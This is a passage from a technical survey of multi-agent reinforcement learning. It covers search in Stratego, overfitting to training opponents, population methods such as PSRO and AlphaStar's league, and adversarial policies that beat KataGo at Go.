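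The constant $\beta$ keeps the new policy close to the network's. In the one-card game, calling and folding have equal values at equilibrium, so a search that picked the best action might always fold. If the network called two thirds of bets and the reference were uniform, the updated policy would call 65% of them. The search keeps nearly all the randomness that the network learned in self-play, where folding too often would have encouraged bluffing.

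The method also avoids solving the rest of the game. It makes the same kind of update as training, but uses far more computation on one position. The update can be larger than a training update because it doesn't affect the policy in other positions and the rollouts estimate each move's value more accurately. If training updates tend to improve the policy, one more should help too.

This guarantee is weaker than the one DeepStack's theorem provides, and it depends on how accurate the networks are. *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023), which introduced the approach, supports it with tests on smaller games. Search lowered approximate exploitability in phantom tic-tac-toe and abrupt dark hex, and it did better than the leading poker-style methods in Hanabi, a cooperative card game.

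### Which parts matter

Sokota and colleagues tested the search by changing one or two settings at a time. The table gives each version's Elo rating and computing time per move on one H100.

| Version | Seconds per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Move network without search | 0.004 | 2095 |
| Full search | 1.26 | 2218 |
| 200 rollouts instead of 1,000 | 0.50 | 2189 |
| Rollouts of 10 moves instead of 40 | 0.46 | 2189 |
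| Both reductions | 0.26 | 2169 |
| No pull towards the reference policy | 1.26 | 2174 |
| No pull towards the move network | 1.26 | 1733 |
| Beliefs that assume random play | 1.07 | 2148 |

Search added 123 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two thirds of games against the network alone. Most of the smaller differences in the table are within the margin of error. Even the version that guessed the hidden pieces by assuming the opponent played at random appears to have been stronger than the network without search.

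The pull towards the move network made by far the largest difference. Without it, searching gave a rating 362 points lower than not searching. Sokota and colleagues explain that the rollouts simulate both sides playing like the move network, so an unrestricted search learns to exploit peculiarities in that network's play that other opponents don't share.

Sokota and colleagues also tested parts of the training method and found that keeping either the regularisation or the learning rate constant hurt performance. Training only on the moves with the largest estimated advantages, positive or negative, made the final program stronger than training on every move, and cut the time per training round by a factor of about 2.5. Straka and colleagues found that the same filter halved the computation per training round in Generals.io. Sokota and colleagues didn't retune the other settings after each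 change, so their tests might overstate how much each part helps.

Search also helped in other games. In dou dizhu, Ataraxos with search beat its own policy network by 0.107 points per game, and search raised its margin over PerfectDou from 0.152 to 0.199. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per side, the program without search won 26 games, lost 21 and drew 3 against Niemeijer. With search, it won 31, lost 14 and drew 5, even though he had already had 50 games to study its style. The improvement fits the other results, but chance could explain a difference this large over 50 games.

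### Niemeijer and the demonstration games

Niemeijer has won four world championships and 15 Dutch titles, and has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the world rankings. In the 20-game series of standard Stratego described earlier, Ataraxos beat him 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws, which is a score of 85% if a draw counts as half a win.

The terms encouraged him to look for weaknesses. He had time to prepare between games and knew the program would not adapt. His one win and four draws earned him $300 on top of his $1,000 fee. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* has recordings of all the games.

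Ataraxos played a fixed strategy that randomized its moves and setups. It drew a new setup for every game, and it surrounds its flag with bombs only about two thirds of the time. Niemeijer could learn its tendencies, but not where the flag would be in the next game.

After the series, visitors to the 2025 world championship played 40 games against Ataraxos and won two. These games tested Ataraxos against a wider range of styles, but they were demonstration games, and the visitors did not have the paid preparation that Niemeijer had.

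### How robust is Ataraxos?

The results are strong evidence that Ataraxos is better than the best human players. They also make it unlikely that Ataraxos has a weakness an expert could easily find and exploit repeatedly. Niemeijer had good reasons to look for one and enough games to try several plans.

But the series is very weak evidence about exploitability. Niemeijer lost an average of 0.7 per game on a scale from −1 to +1, and results against a losing opponent give no positive lower bound on exploitability. The poker programs that lost heavily to local best response had also played close matches against one another.

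Nobody has calculated exploitability for full Stratego. An exact calculation is far from feasible, and local best response would have to track a probability for each possible arrangement of the hidden pieces. Researchers could instead train an opponent against Ataraxos, and its published code makes this easier, but Sokota and colleagues report no such test.

Running that test with search would take a lot of compute. In training, an average game lasted about 640 moves per side. At 1.26 seconds per move, Ataraxos would need about 13 minutes of H100 time to play its side of such a game. A million games would take more than 220,000 processor-hours, about 80 times as much as the main training run used. The test could need much less, because games against people are shorter and an opponent might need fewer than a million games. Testing the move network without search would take even less compute,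 but any weakness found that way might disappear once search was switched on.

The search could also be improved. Since it imitates a single training update, extra computation eventually stops helping. Sokota and colleagues suggest borrowing ideas from *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026), which describes a program that reached superhuman level at Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only part of the board. Like the poker programs, Zhang and Sandholm's method solves part of the game during play, but it doesn't need to list every hidden state the players might consider possible.

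## Overfitting to training opponents, and training against a population

A learning agent encounters only the situations that its training opponents create. If those opponents share a habit, the agent can learn to rely on it and then play badly against anyone who lacks it. Researchers call this overfitting, the term also used for a model that fits its training data too closely.

In the one-card betting game, for example, a player 2 who trains only against someone who bluffs too often learns to call every bet, and then loses more than necessary to a player 1 who never bluffs. This weakness doesn't show up in player 2's training results, because every opponent in training bluffs.

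Overfitting is a separate problem from cycling because it can affect a policy that has stopped changing. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is not vulnerable to overfitting, but most trained agents fall short of equilibrium, so researchers have to measure how they perform against opponents they did not face in training.

### Pairing agents from separate runs

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured it by swapping partners. They trained the same pair of agents several times, changing only the random seed, and then let player 1 from one run play with player 2 from another. For each pairing they recorded the two players' combined score, averaged over 100 games. They call the resulting grid a joint-policy correlation matrix. If $\bar D$ is the average score of agents that trained together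 and $\bar O$ the average for agents from different runs, the proportional loss is

$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

The agents moved around small mazes and saw only the part near them. In laser tag, a player scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam, which sends the victim to a new starting place. In gathering, players score a point for each apple they collect. In pathfinding, each player scores a point when both have reached their destinations.

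| Task | Trained together | Trained apart | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% |
| Gathering | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% |
| Pathfinding | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2% |

When agents played with others that had trained in exactly the same way but not alongside them, the laser tag score fell by a third on the smallest map and by almost three quarters on the largest, where the agents see a smaller share of the maze. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the other two tasks avoided such a drop because the players hardly need to take account of each other.

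None of these tasks is strictly zero-sum. A player who gets tagged in laser tag loses no points, so the combined score is the number of successful tags. In a zero-sum game the combined score would always be zero, so this version of the measure would detect nothing. The experiment shows how closely agents can fit themselves to one partner, but it doesn't measure how much a chess or poker agent would lose against an opponent it hadn't trained with.

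### Simulated sumo

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) found overfitting in contests between simulated bodies. In their sumo game, each body tries to knock the other down or push it out of a round ring. One version uses humanoids with 17 powered joints, and the other uses four-legged "ants" with eight. The winner gets 1,000 points and the loser gets −1,000. Both players get −1,000 for a draw, so sumo isn't quite zero-sum either, though it comes much closer than laser tag.

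Agents that trained for a very long time became good at beating their own opponent but did not generalise to opponents from runs with a different seed. Their win rates also swung during training as each side adjusted to the other's latest changes.

As a remedy, Bansal and colleagues trained a pool of three policies together. In each game, a policy faced a randomly chosen member of the pool, in its current form or an earlier one. They then played the best of the three against the best of three policies that had each trained alone, over 800 games at each stage of training. The humanoid from the pool did much better than the one trained alone. Training in a pool made little difference for the ants, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that ants from different runs behave too similarly for the pool to add much variety.

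### Playing against past versions

The agent's own past versions provide variety with less computation. The program periodically saves a copy of the network and uses the old copies as opponents in some games. Each new version then has to keep beating the old ones, which also helps prevent forgetting.

Bansal and colleagues tested how far back in the training history to go when choosing opponents. They drew each opponent at random from the versions between $\delta v$ and $v$, where $v$ is the number of the latest version. Setting $\delta = 1$ means always playing the latest version, and $\delta = 0$ means drawing from the whole history. They then matched the four resulting agents against one another at many points in training. The games missing from the table were draws.

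| Opponents used in training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Latest fifth of history | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Latest half of history | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training only against the latest version gave the fewest wins for both bodies. Bansal and colleagues offer a plausible reason why the best window differed between them. An untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so an agent learns nothing from games against very early versions. An untrained ant stays on its feet and gets in the way, so it is a usable opponent in a small ring. The experiment covered only two bodies and one game, which is too few to give a general rule for the window.

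OpenAI used past versions on a far larger scale for the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which runs five copies of one network, one for each hero. It played against its latest version in 80% of training games and against older versions in the other 20%. The reward included extras for actions such as collecting resources, but the program subtracted the other team's reward to keep the game zero-sum.

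OpenAI Five trained from June 2018 to April 2019. On 13 April 2019, it beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. The match used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out a few items.

Two games reveal little about hidden weaknesses, so OpenAI then let the public play OpenAI Five for four days to look for them. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before the main part of the game had begun. Excluding all the abandoned games, it still won 99.0%. Its 42 losses were to 29 of the 3,193 teams, so at least one team beat it more than once.

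It is hard to tell how much the older opponents contributed, because Berner and colleagues set many details of the system from early trials without testing each one separately, and they also randomised the heroes and items in training games to add variety. The method could also produce a stronger agent. OpenAI trained a new agent from scratch with the final settings, using about a fifth of the computation, and the new agent beat the original in over 98% of games.

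### Prioritised sampling

Drawing old versions at random wastes games on opponents that the agent already beats every time. OpenAI Five reduced this waste by lowering the chance of meeting an old version whenever the current one beat it. The developers of AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, based the choice directly on win rates and called the method prioritised fictitious self-play. If the learner beats opponent $B$ with probability $p_B$, it meets $B$ with probability

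$$P(B) = \frac{(1-p_B)^k}{\sum_C (1-p_C)^k},$$

where the sum runs over all stored opponents and a larger $k$ concentrates the games on the hardest ones. Fictitious play, which gives every old policy the same weight, corresponds to $k = 0$.

Suppose the learner beats A in 90% of games, B in 60% and C in 20%. With $k = 1$ the weights are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to 1.3, so the learner plays C in 0.8/1.3 = 62% of its games. The last column of the table instead uses the weight $p(1-p)$, the variance of the result, which is largest for even matches.

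| Opponent | Learner's win rate | Share with $k=1$ | Share with $k=2$ | Share with weight $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 8% | 1% | 18% |
| B | 60% | 31% | 20% | 49% |
| C | 20% | 62% | 79% | 33% |

Now suppose that practice against C raises the learner's win rate against C to 70%, but its win rate against A falls to 50%. With $k = 1$, the shares become 42% for A, 33% for B and 25% for C, so A automatically comes back into training.

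This correction needs up-to-date win rates. An opponent that the learner beats every time gets no games, so the program would not notice if the learner started losing to it later. Giving every opponent a small minimum share of the games avoids this. A large $k$ carries a different risk, since very one-sided games teach the learner little.

In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) used the $k = 1$ rule to train an agent for the single-player mode of Street Fighter II, where the opponents are the game's 12 built-in characters. The agent learned to beat each of them nearly every time and finished the whole game in more than 60% of attempts. Built-in characters don't learn, so this was an easier problem than training against other agents.

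### Double oracle and PSRO

Win rates show which opponents are hard, but they don't show how to balance the opponents against one another. The double oracle algorithm, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published in 2003, uses an equilibrium for this:

1. Give each player one starting policy.
2. Fill in a table with the payoff of every pairing of stored policies. This table is the metagame.
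3. Compute an equilibrium of the metagame, which gives each player a mix of stored policies.
4. For each player, find a best response to the opponent's mix among all the policies in the full game.
5. If neither best response gains anything, stop. Otherwise add both to the population and return to step 2.

The table runs this on rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock. The game is symmetric, so both players hold the same population.

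| Round | Population | Equilibrium mix | Best response | Exploitability of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | None gains | 0 |

The first two rounds are the same as in the best-response loop that cycles forever. In round 3, that loop would keep only scissors, while double oracle keeps all three throws and finds the exact equilibrium. In any finite two-player zero-sum game, double oracle eventually reaches an equilibrium, because each round adds a new policy until no improvement exists. It may have to add every policy first, as it did here.

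Lanctot and colleagues turned this into a method for large games, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). A neural network learns each best response by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the mix, and the program estimates the payoff table by playing games. PSRO can use different rules to turn the table into a mix. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the cycling best-response loop, equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle.

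A policy trained only against the equilibrium gets no practice in situations that the equilibrium never reaches, so it may handle them badly. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every stored policy a minimum share of each mix. They also built a parallel version, deep cognitive hierarchies, which fixes the number of policies in advance and trains them all at once, each against a mix of the policies at lower levels.

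With ten levels, this version cut the loss from swapping partners in laser tag from 34% to 6% on the smallest map and from 72% to 15% on the largest. On the largest map, the loss was 16% with five levels and 25% with three. The broader training also lowered scores between agents that had trained together, by about 7% on both of these maps and by 17% in pathfinding, where there had been hardly any overfitting.

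Lanctot and colleagues' test on Leduc poker is closer to the zero-sum setting. The game is zero-sum, but during training an agent that tried an illegal move received a penalty that did not apply to its opponent. They left the penalty out when they measured exploitability. Both population methods improved faster at first than neural fictitious self-play, but neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. The population methods won more against fixed opponents, including a player that moved at random.

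Lanctot and colleagues think the difference in exploitability comes from how the methods randomise. PSRO draws one whole policy before the game, while neural fictitious self-play learns how to mix actions in each situation. For example, a population for a ten-throw match of rock-paper-scissors might have three policies: one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. Drawing one at random is safe for the first throw, but an opponent who sees that throw can predict and win the other nine. PSRO would need a much larger population to play the whole match safely. This may help explain why it came close to the worst possible score in most of Rudolph and colleagues' board games with hidden moves.

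### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, usually without seeing what the other side is doing. A surprise early attack can beat a player who is stronger in a long game. For AlphaStar, DeepMind's researchers trained some agents solely to find such attacks. They called the whole set of agents a league.

All the agents started as networks that imitated human games, and then learned by reinforcement learning. From time to time, each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes three roles:

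- Main agents train against themselves and all the frozen players. They are the ones that the researchers want to make strong.
- Main exploiters train only against the main agents. They don't need to play well in general, as long as they find something that the main agents can't handle.
- League exploiters train against all the frozen players, so they look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

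Suppose a main exploiter discovers an early rush that beats the main agent 80% of the time. A frozen copy of the exploiter joins the league, and prioritised sampling often picks that copy as the main agent's opponent until the main agent can stop the rush. Meanwhile, the exploiter can restart from the network trained to imitate humans. This gives it a better chance of finding another weakness, because with its old parameters it would probably keep refining the same rush.

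AlphaStar's developers also tested smaller leagues, on one map and with one of the game's three races. Without exploiters, the main agents were weaker and the league as a whole was easier to exploit. Naive self-play reached a high Elo rating, but its agents did worse against the past version that was hardest for them to beat, a weakness the rating did not show.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that an early version of the system challenged two of the world's best players in January 2019, and that the final version played the full game under conditions that professionals had approved. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the final version reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players. This is a weaker result than beating the champion. It also can't be credited to the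 training league alone, because imitating human games gave that league a wide range of openings that self-play from scratch might not have found.

### How large a population needs to be

Czarnecki and colleagues, who proposed the spinning-top picture of games, also asked when training against a population is certain to make progress. They start with an idealised game whose policies fall into layers. Every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one, and policies beat one another in cycles only within a layer. The learner keeps a population of fixed size and in each round replaces one member with a new policy that beats every current member.

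This procedure reaches the top if the population is at least as large as the widest layer it still has to pass through. To see why, suppose the members are all different and belong to one layer. No policy can beat itself, so a newcomer that beats every member must be a policy the population doesn't yet contain. Once the population contains the whole layer, any newcomer must therefore come from a higher layer.

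For example, rock-paper-scissors could have a fourth policy that beats all three throws. A learner that only has to beat its latest version can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back without ever finding the fourth policy. If the population holds all three throws, only the fourth policy beats them all. Rock and paper alone would be enough here, since scissors loses to rock. The theorem gives a sufficient population size, but a smaller population sometimes works.

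Real games don't have such neat layers, so a second theorem uses the groups that Czarnecki and colleagues obtained by repeatedly removing the policies in the metagame's equilibrium. If a population contains a complete group, any policy that beats every member belongs to a stronger group. This is because the group's members made up the equilibrium of all the policies remaining when the group was removed, so none of those policies can beat the equilibrium mix on average. A policy that beats every member also beats the mix, so it must have been removed earlier, as part of a stronger group.

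Neither theorem gives a usable number, because finding the size of the widest layer would require searching the whole game, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly. The theorems also assume that training always finds a policy that beats every member of the population, but reinforcement learning may find one that beats most members and loses to the rest.

Czarnecki and colleagues therefore tried a looser rule on the samples of about 1,000 agents they had built for each board game. They started with a population of the weakest agents and, in each round, replaced its oldest member with the weakest agent that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size that varied by game, almost all runs reached the strongest agents. In the disc game, where strategies beat each other only in cycles, no population size prevented cycling. A single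 opponent was enough in a game where strategies are strictly ranked.

### Why variety matters more than numbers

The second theorem requires the population to cover a group, which a large number of similar policies won't do. If 98 members of a population always play rock, one plays paper and one plays scissors, the best response to a randomly drawn member is to play paper every time, so the extra copies of rock make the training worse. Weighting the members by an equilibrium mix, as in Nash averaging, would remove the effect of the copies, but it couldn't add a style that the population lacked.

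Variety among training opponents can come from human games, exploiters, or different random starting points, as in the humanoid sumo pool. Some versions of PSRO also add a term to the training objective that rewards a new policy for choosing different actions from those the stored policies choose. But behaving very differently does not guarantee that a new policy is useful, because two policies can differ in thousands of harmless moves and still lose to the same attack.

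Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, measure usefulness directly. For a population $\Pi$, they define population exploitability as the lowest exploitability that any mix of its members can reach:

$$\text{PE}(\Pi) = \min_{\sigma \in \Delta(\Pi)} \text{expl}(\sigma),$$

where $\Delta(\Pi)$ is the set of all such mixes. In round 2 of the rock-paper-scissors example, the population was rock and paper. Double oracle chose paper alone, because paper beats rock, and that choice has an exploitability of 1. A mix of one third rock and two thirds paper would lose only a third of a point per game to scissors or to paper, so the population exploitability is 1/3. The population was better than the mix that double oracle drew from it, because the small payoff table contains no scissors.

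Zhang and colleagues prove that for any rule that computes the mix from the table of stored policies alone, and for every $N$, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with $N$ policies in which PSRO with that rule either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every policy first. Some of these games have an equilibrium that uses only $S$ policies, where $S$ can be as low as 1, and PSRO would need to add at most $S + 2$ policies if its rule could use the full game. They constructed each game to make a given rule fail, so the theorem doesn't show that PSRO performs this badly in ordinary games.

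Their method, Global PSRO, tries several possible additions and keeps the one that improves the population most:

1. It forms a set of mixes over the current population, one from a standard rule and the rest at random.
2. It trains a response to each mix. One network does this for all of them by taking the mix as an input.
3. For each response, it estimates what the population exploitability would be if that response joined. One program adjusts the mix to lose as little as possible while a learning opponent tries to beat it.
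4. It adds the response with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent that trained against the enlarged population in step 3.

The table gives estimated population exploitability in the 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel. Every method had the same total number of game steps, and Global PSRO's total included the steps it used to compare candidates.

| Method | After 19 million steps | After 154 million steps |
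|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.046 |
| PSRO with equilibrium mix | 0.579 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with equal weights | 0.500 | 0.230 |
| Best version with a reward for variety | 0.554 | 0.149 |
| Best version with one shared network | 0.244 | 0.132 |

The last two rows show whichever version had the lowest score at the time. Global PSRO started out more exploitable than the best shared-network version but finished with about a third of its exploitability. When Zhang and colleagues chose the new policy at random from the same candidates, or trained only one candidate, the results got much worse, which suggests that comparing candidates produced most of the gain. In Kuhn poker, a very small game, ordinary PSRO did as well as Global PSRO or slightly better.

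Exact calculation takes too much computation in Goofspiel, so the figures for that game come from trained opponents and may be too low. The study compared Global PSRO only with other forms of PSRO, not with the regularised policy gradients that had clearly beaten the original PSRO.

### Street Fighter

Li and colleagues compared population methods with simpler ones on a full video game. In their two-player test, both agents controlled the same Street Fighter II character, Ryu, and saw only the screen. The agents could perform special moves with a single action instead of a sequence of buttons. Winning and losing alone gave too weak a signal, so the training reward also counted damage dealt and received.

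Independent learning trains one agent for each side, always against the other's latest version. A variant lets one side learn faster than the other. The population methods were fictitious self-play, PSRO and a small league with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side. All three started from an agent trained against the hardest built-in opponent. To estimate exploitability, Li and colleagues froze each method's highest-rated agent and trained a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving. The table gives separate figures for the left and right sides of the screen.

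| Method | Training steps (millions) | Elo rating | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in training only | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Independent, two speeds | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
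| Hardest built-in opponents | – | 1395 / 1541 | – |

The league and PSRO produced much higher ratings than independent learning. They were also less exploitable than the agent that had met only built-in opponents, and Li and colleagues conclude that two-player training makes policies more robust. But the improvement in robustness is small and doesn't depend on having a population. Averaged over the two sides, the new opponent won 94% of games against the league, 92.5% against PSRO and 93.5% against independent learning. These differences are within the variation between the three training runs.

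People could also beat the agents rather consistently by staying in a defensive posture and timing low kicks well, although the agents had learned some sound habits, such as blocking when a person attacked. The agents in a population all come from the same learning method, and here they also started from the same network. If none of them discovers the low-kick strategy, they never have to learn to stop it, however many there are.

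The results within the league looked much better. At one stage of training, the current main agent on the left beat every opponent on the right except the right-hand main agent. An agent can therefore beat almost every opponent in its league and still be vulnerable to a beginner's tactic.

### What a population costs

A league trains several agents to obtain one good one. In the Street Fighter study, league training used about 14 times as many steps as independent learning. PSRO trains a new policy in every round and must also update its payoff table. With 50 policies on each side, the table has 2,500 pairings, so at 1,000 games per pairing, measuring the results alone takes 2.5 million games. Adding one more policy to each side creates another 101 pairings.

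The finished population is also awkward to use because, as in fictitious play, the guarantee holds only for the mix of policies. Lanctot and colleagues found that with an unfamiliar partner on the smallest laser tag map, the top policy alone lost 15%, compared with 6% for the mix. On the largest map, the top policy did slightly better than the mix.

Single-policy methods have produced superhuman play without these drawbacks, as Ataraxos did at Stratego. Regularisation makes a policy randomise its actions in each situation. Hidden-information games require this, and a mix of whole policies does it poorly, so there is little reason to start by training a population for these games.

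A league is easier to justify in long real-time games, where a successful strategy may take minutes of coordinated action and small random variations are unlikely to find it. Exploiters can search for such strategies directly, and AlphaStar's smaller experiments suggest that they helped. Nobody has compared a league with a well-tuned regularised policy on a game of that size using the same amount of compute. Saving old versions and using them in a fifth of training games, as OpenAI Five did, requires little more than disk space, so it makes sense to try that before building a league.

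## Opponents trained to find weaknesses: the case of Go

AlphaStar's exploiters attacked agents that were still learning, to make them stronger. Researchers can use the same idea to find out how a finished agent can be beaten. They freeze the agent, called the victim, and train an adversary that is rewarded only for beating it. The adversary is learning a best response to one fixed opponent, so it doesn't need to play well against anyone else. It may learn a strategy that would lose to a beginner, as happened in the best-known cases.

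### Winning without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked agents that Bansal and colleagues had trained to control simulated bodies in sumo and similar contests. These victims had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps against old versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained with PPO for 20 million time steps. It could see how the victim moved but had no access to the victim's network.

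In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker, trained through self-play, won 47% of games. The adversary won 86%. It lay on the ground in contorted positions throughout, and the runner fell over without any contact.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would confuse the runner. A blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1% of games. They then hid the blocker from the runner by always giving the runner a typical starting position as the blocker's location. The table gives the blocker's win rate.

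| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | At most 1% |

When the runner can't see its opponent, it does worse against an ordinary blocker but becomes nearly unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary therefore wins by influencing what the runner sees, since it hardly blocks the runner's path.

The attack worked less well in other contests. In a penalty shoot-out, random and limp opponents already won 30% to 50% of games against the victims, so unfamiliar behaviour alone explains part of the adversary's success there. In humanoid sumo, where falling over loses the game, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. Four-legged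 ants were even harder to attack. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the adversary controls fewer of the numbers the victim observes (15 for an ant's joints, 24 for a humanoid's), though two body types are weak evidence for a general rule.

Training the runner against its adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runner, and the new adversary won at least as often as the first had. It had to use a different method, tripping the runner by lying in its path.

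### The attack on KataGo

The simulated humanoids were clumsy by human standards, so greater skill might have removed such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. They estimate that the version they attacked is stronger than any human when it runs more than about 128 search simulations per move.

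The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the searching program would. The adversary's search instead used its own network for its moves and KataGo's network for the replies, so it could find moves that work against KataGo and perhaps against no other opponent.

The adversary's network started from random weights and was small, using about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues first trained it against early published versions of KataGo, because a random network would lose every game to the latest one. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved it on to a later version. Once it could beat the latest network playing without search, they gave KataGo more and more simulations, up to 131,072 per move.

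The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while the computer scoring rules still favoured the adversary. This is arguably a technicality, but KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on and was set to use. The attack also stopped working once KataGo ran 32 search simulations per move.

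Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and repeated the attack. The second adversary found a more serious weakness. It trained on about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, but used 14% as much computation because each game against a searching opponent takes a lot of computation. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations. The table gives the finished adversary's results against KataGo without the ban on passing.

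| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

If the adversary takes each colour equally often, winning 97.3% of games puts KataGo's exploitability at 0.946 or more, out of a maximum of 1. As in chess, though, strong and weak programs can both have high exploitability. The adversary's own weakness is more revealing. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points with one colour and 65.5 with the other. On a public server it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

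The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the adversary. The spinning-top picture of games, in which cycles become rare at high skill levels, gives no reason to expect this cycle, because it links very strong players to very weak ones.

### How the trap works

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19×19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points normally can't be captured, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

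The adversary's trap has three stages:

1. It builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. It places its own stones around the outside of the ring, often leaving gaps.
3. It fills the empty points next to the ring and captures the whole thing.

The adversary must meanwhile hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. KataGo usually has plenty of time to save its ring of stones, for example by capturing some of the surrounding stones, but it plays elsewhere. For most of the game, its network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, considered the trap easy for a human to see and avoid.

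Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by one stone, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The network's internal activity was similar for both positions until the 26th layer, where a few channels responded very differently. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. These results narrow down where the network goes wrong, but don't explain what those channels compute.

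### Was the access unfair?

No human opponent can look up KataGo's likely reply to every move, or play it a million times while it stays the same. The match was unfair as a contest of Go skill, but its purpose was to find out whether KataGo had a weakness. Anyone with a copy of an open-source program has the same access. Many deployed systems also stay fixed for long periods, so an attacker can practise against them in private.

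The stronger reply is that people can use the trap without any special access to the program. Pelrine learned it by studying the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the KGS server, a version of KataGo that someone else ran. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a professional beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have since reproduced the trap against several programs.

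The adversary transferred poorly to other programs. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both at superhuman settings. It still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so its predictions were often wrong. Pelrine, by contrast, could adjust when a program did something unexpected. The low win rates are therefore stronger evidence that the adversary was closely fitted to KataGo than that the other programs were safe.

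Access did matter for discovering the trap. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. Finding it took a large automated search, but afterwards a skilled person could learn the trap from the game records and use it.

### Would more search be enough?

With unlimited search, a program would foresee every capture. Wang and colleagues tested how close realistic amounts of search come to this. From games KataGo lost, Pelrine picked ten positions in which it had its last chance to win. With the original 1,600 simulations, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. With 50,000 it found a winning move in five, and with 500,000 in eight.

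Those games came from an earlier adversary that had trained against KataGo with at most 256 simulations. The finished adversary had trained against far more search and set deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with 10 million simulations, the decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in 25 wins against a KataGo that searched less. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations and had it search them with a billion, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

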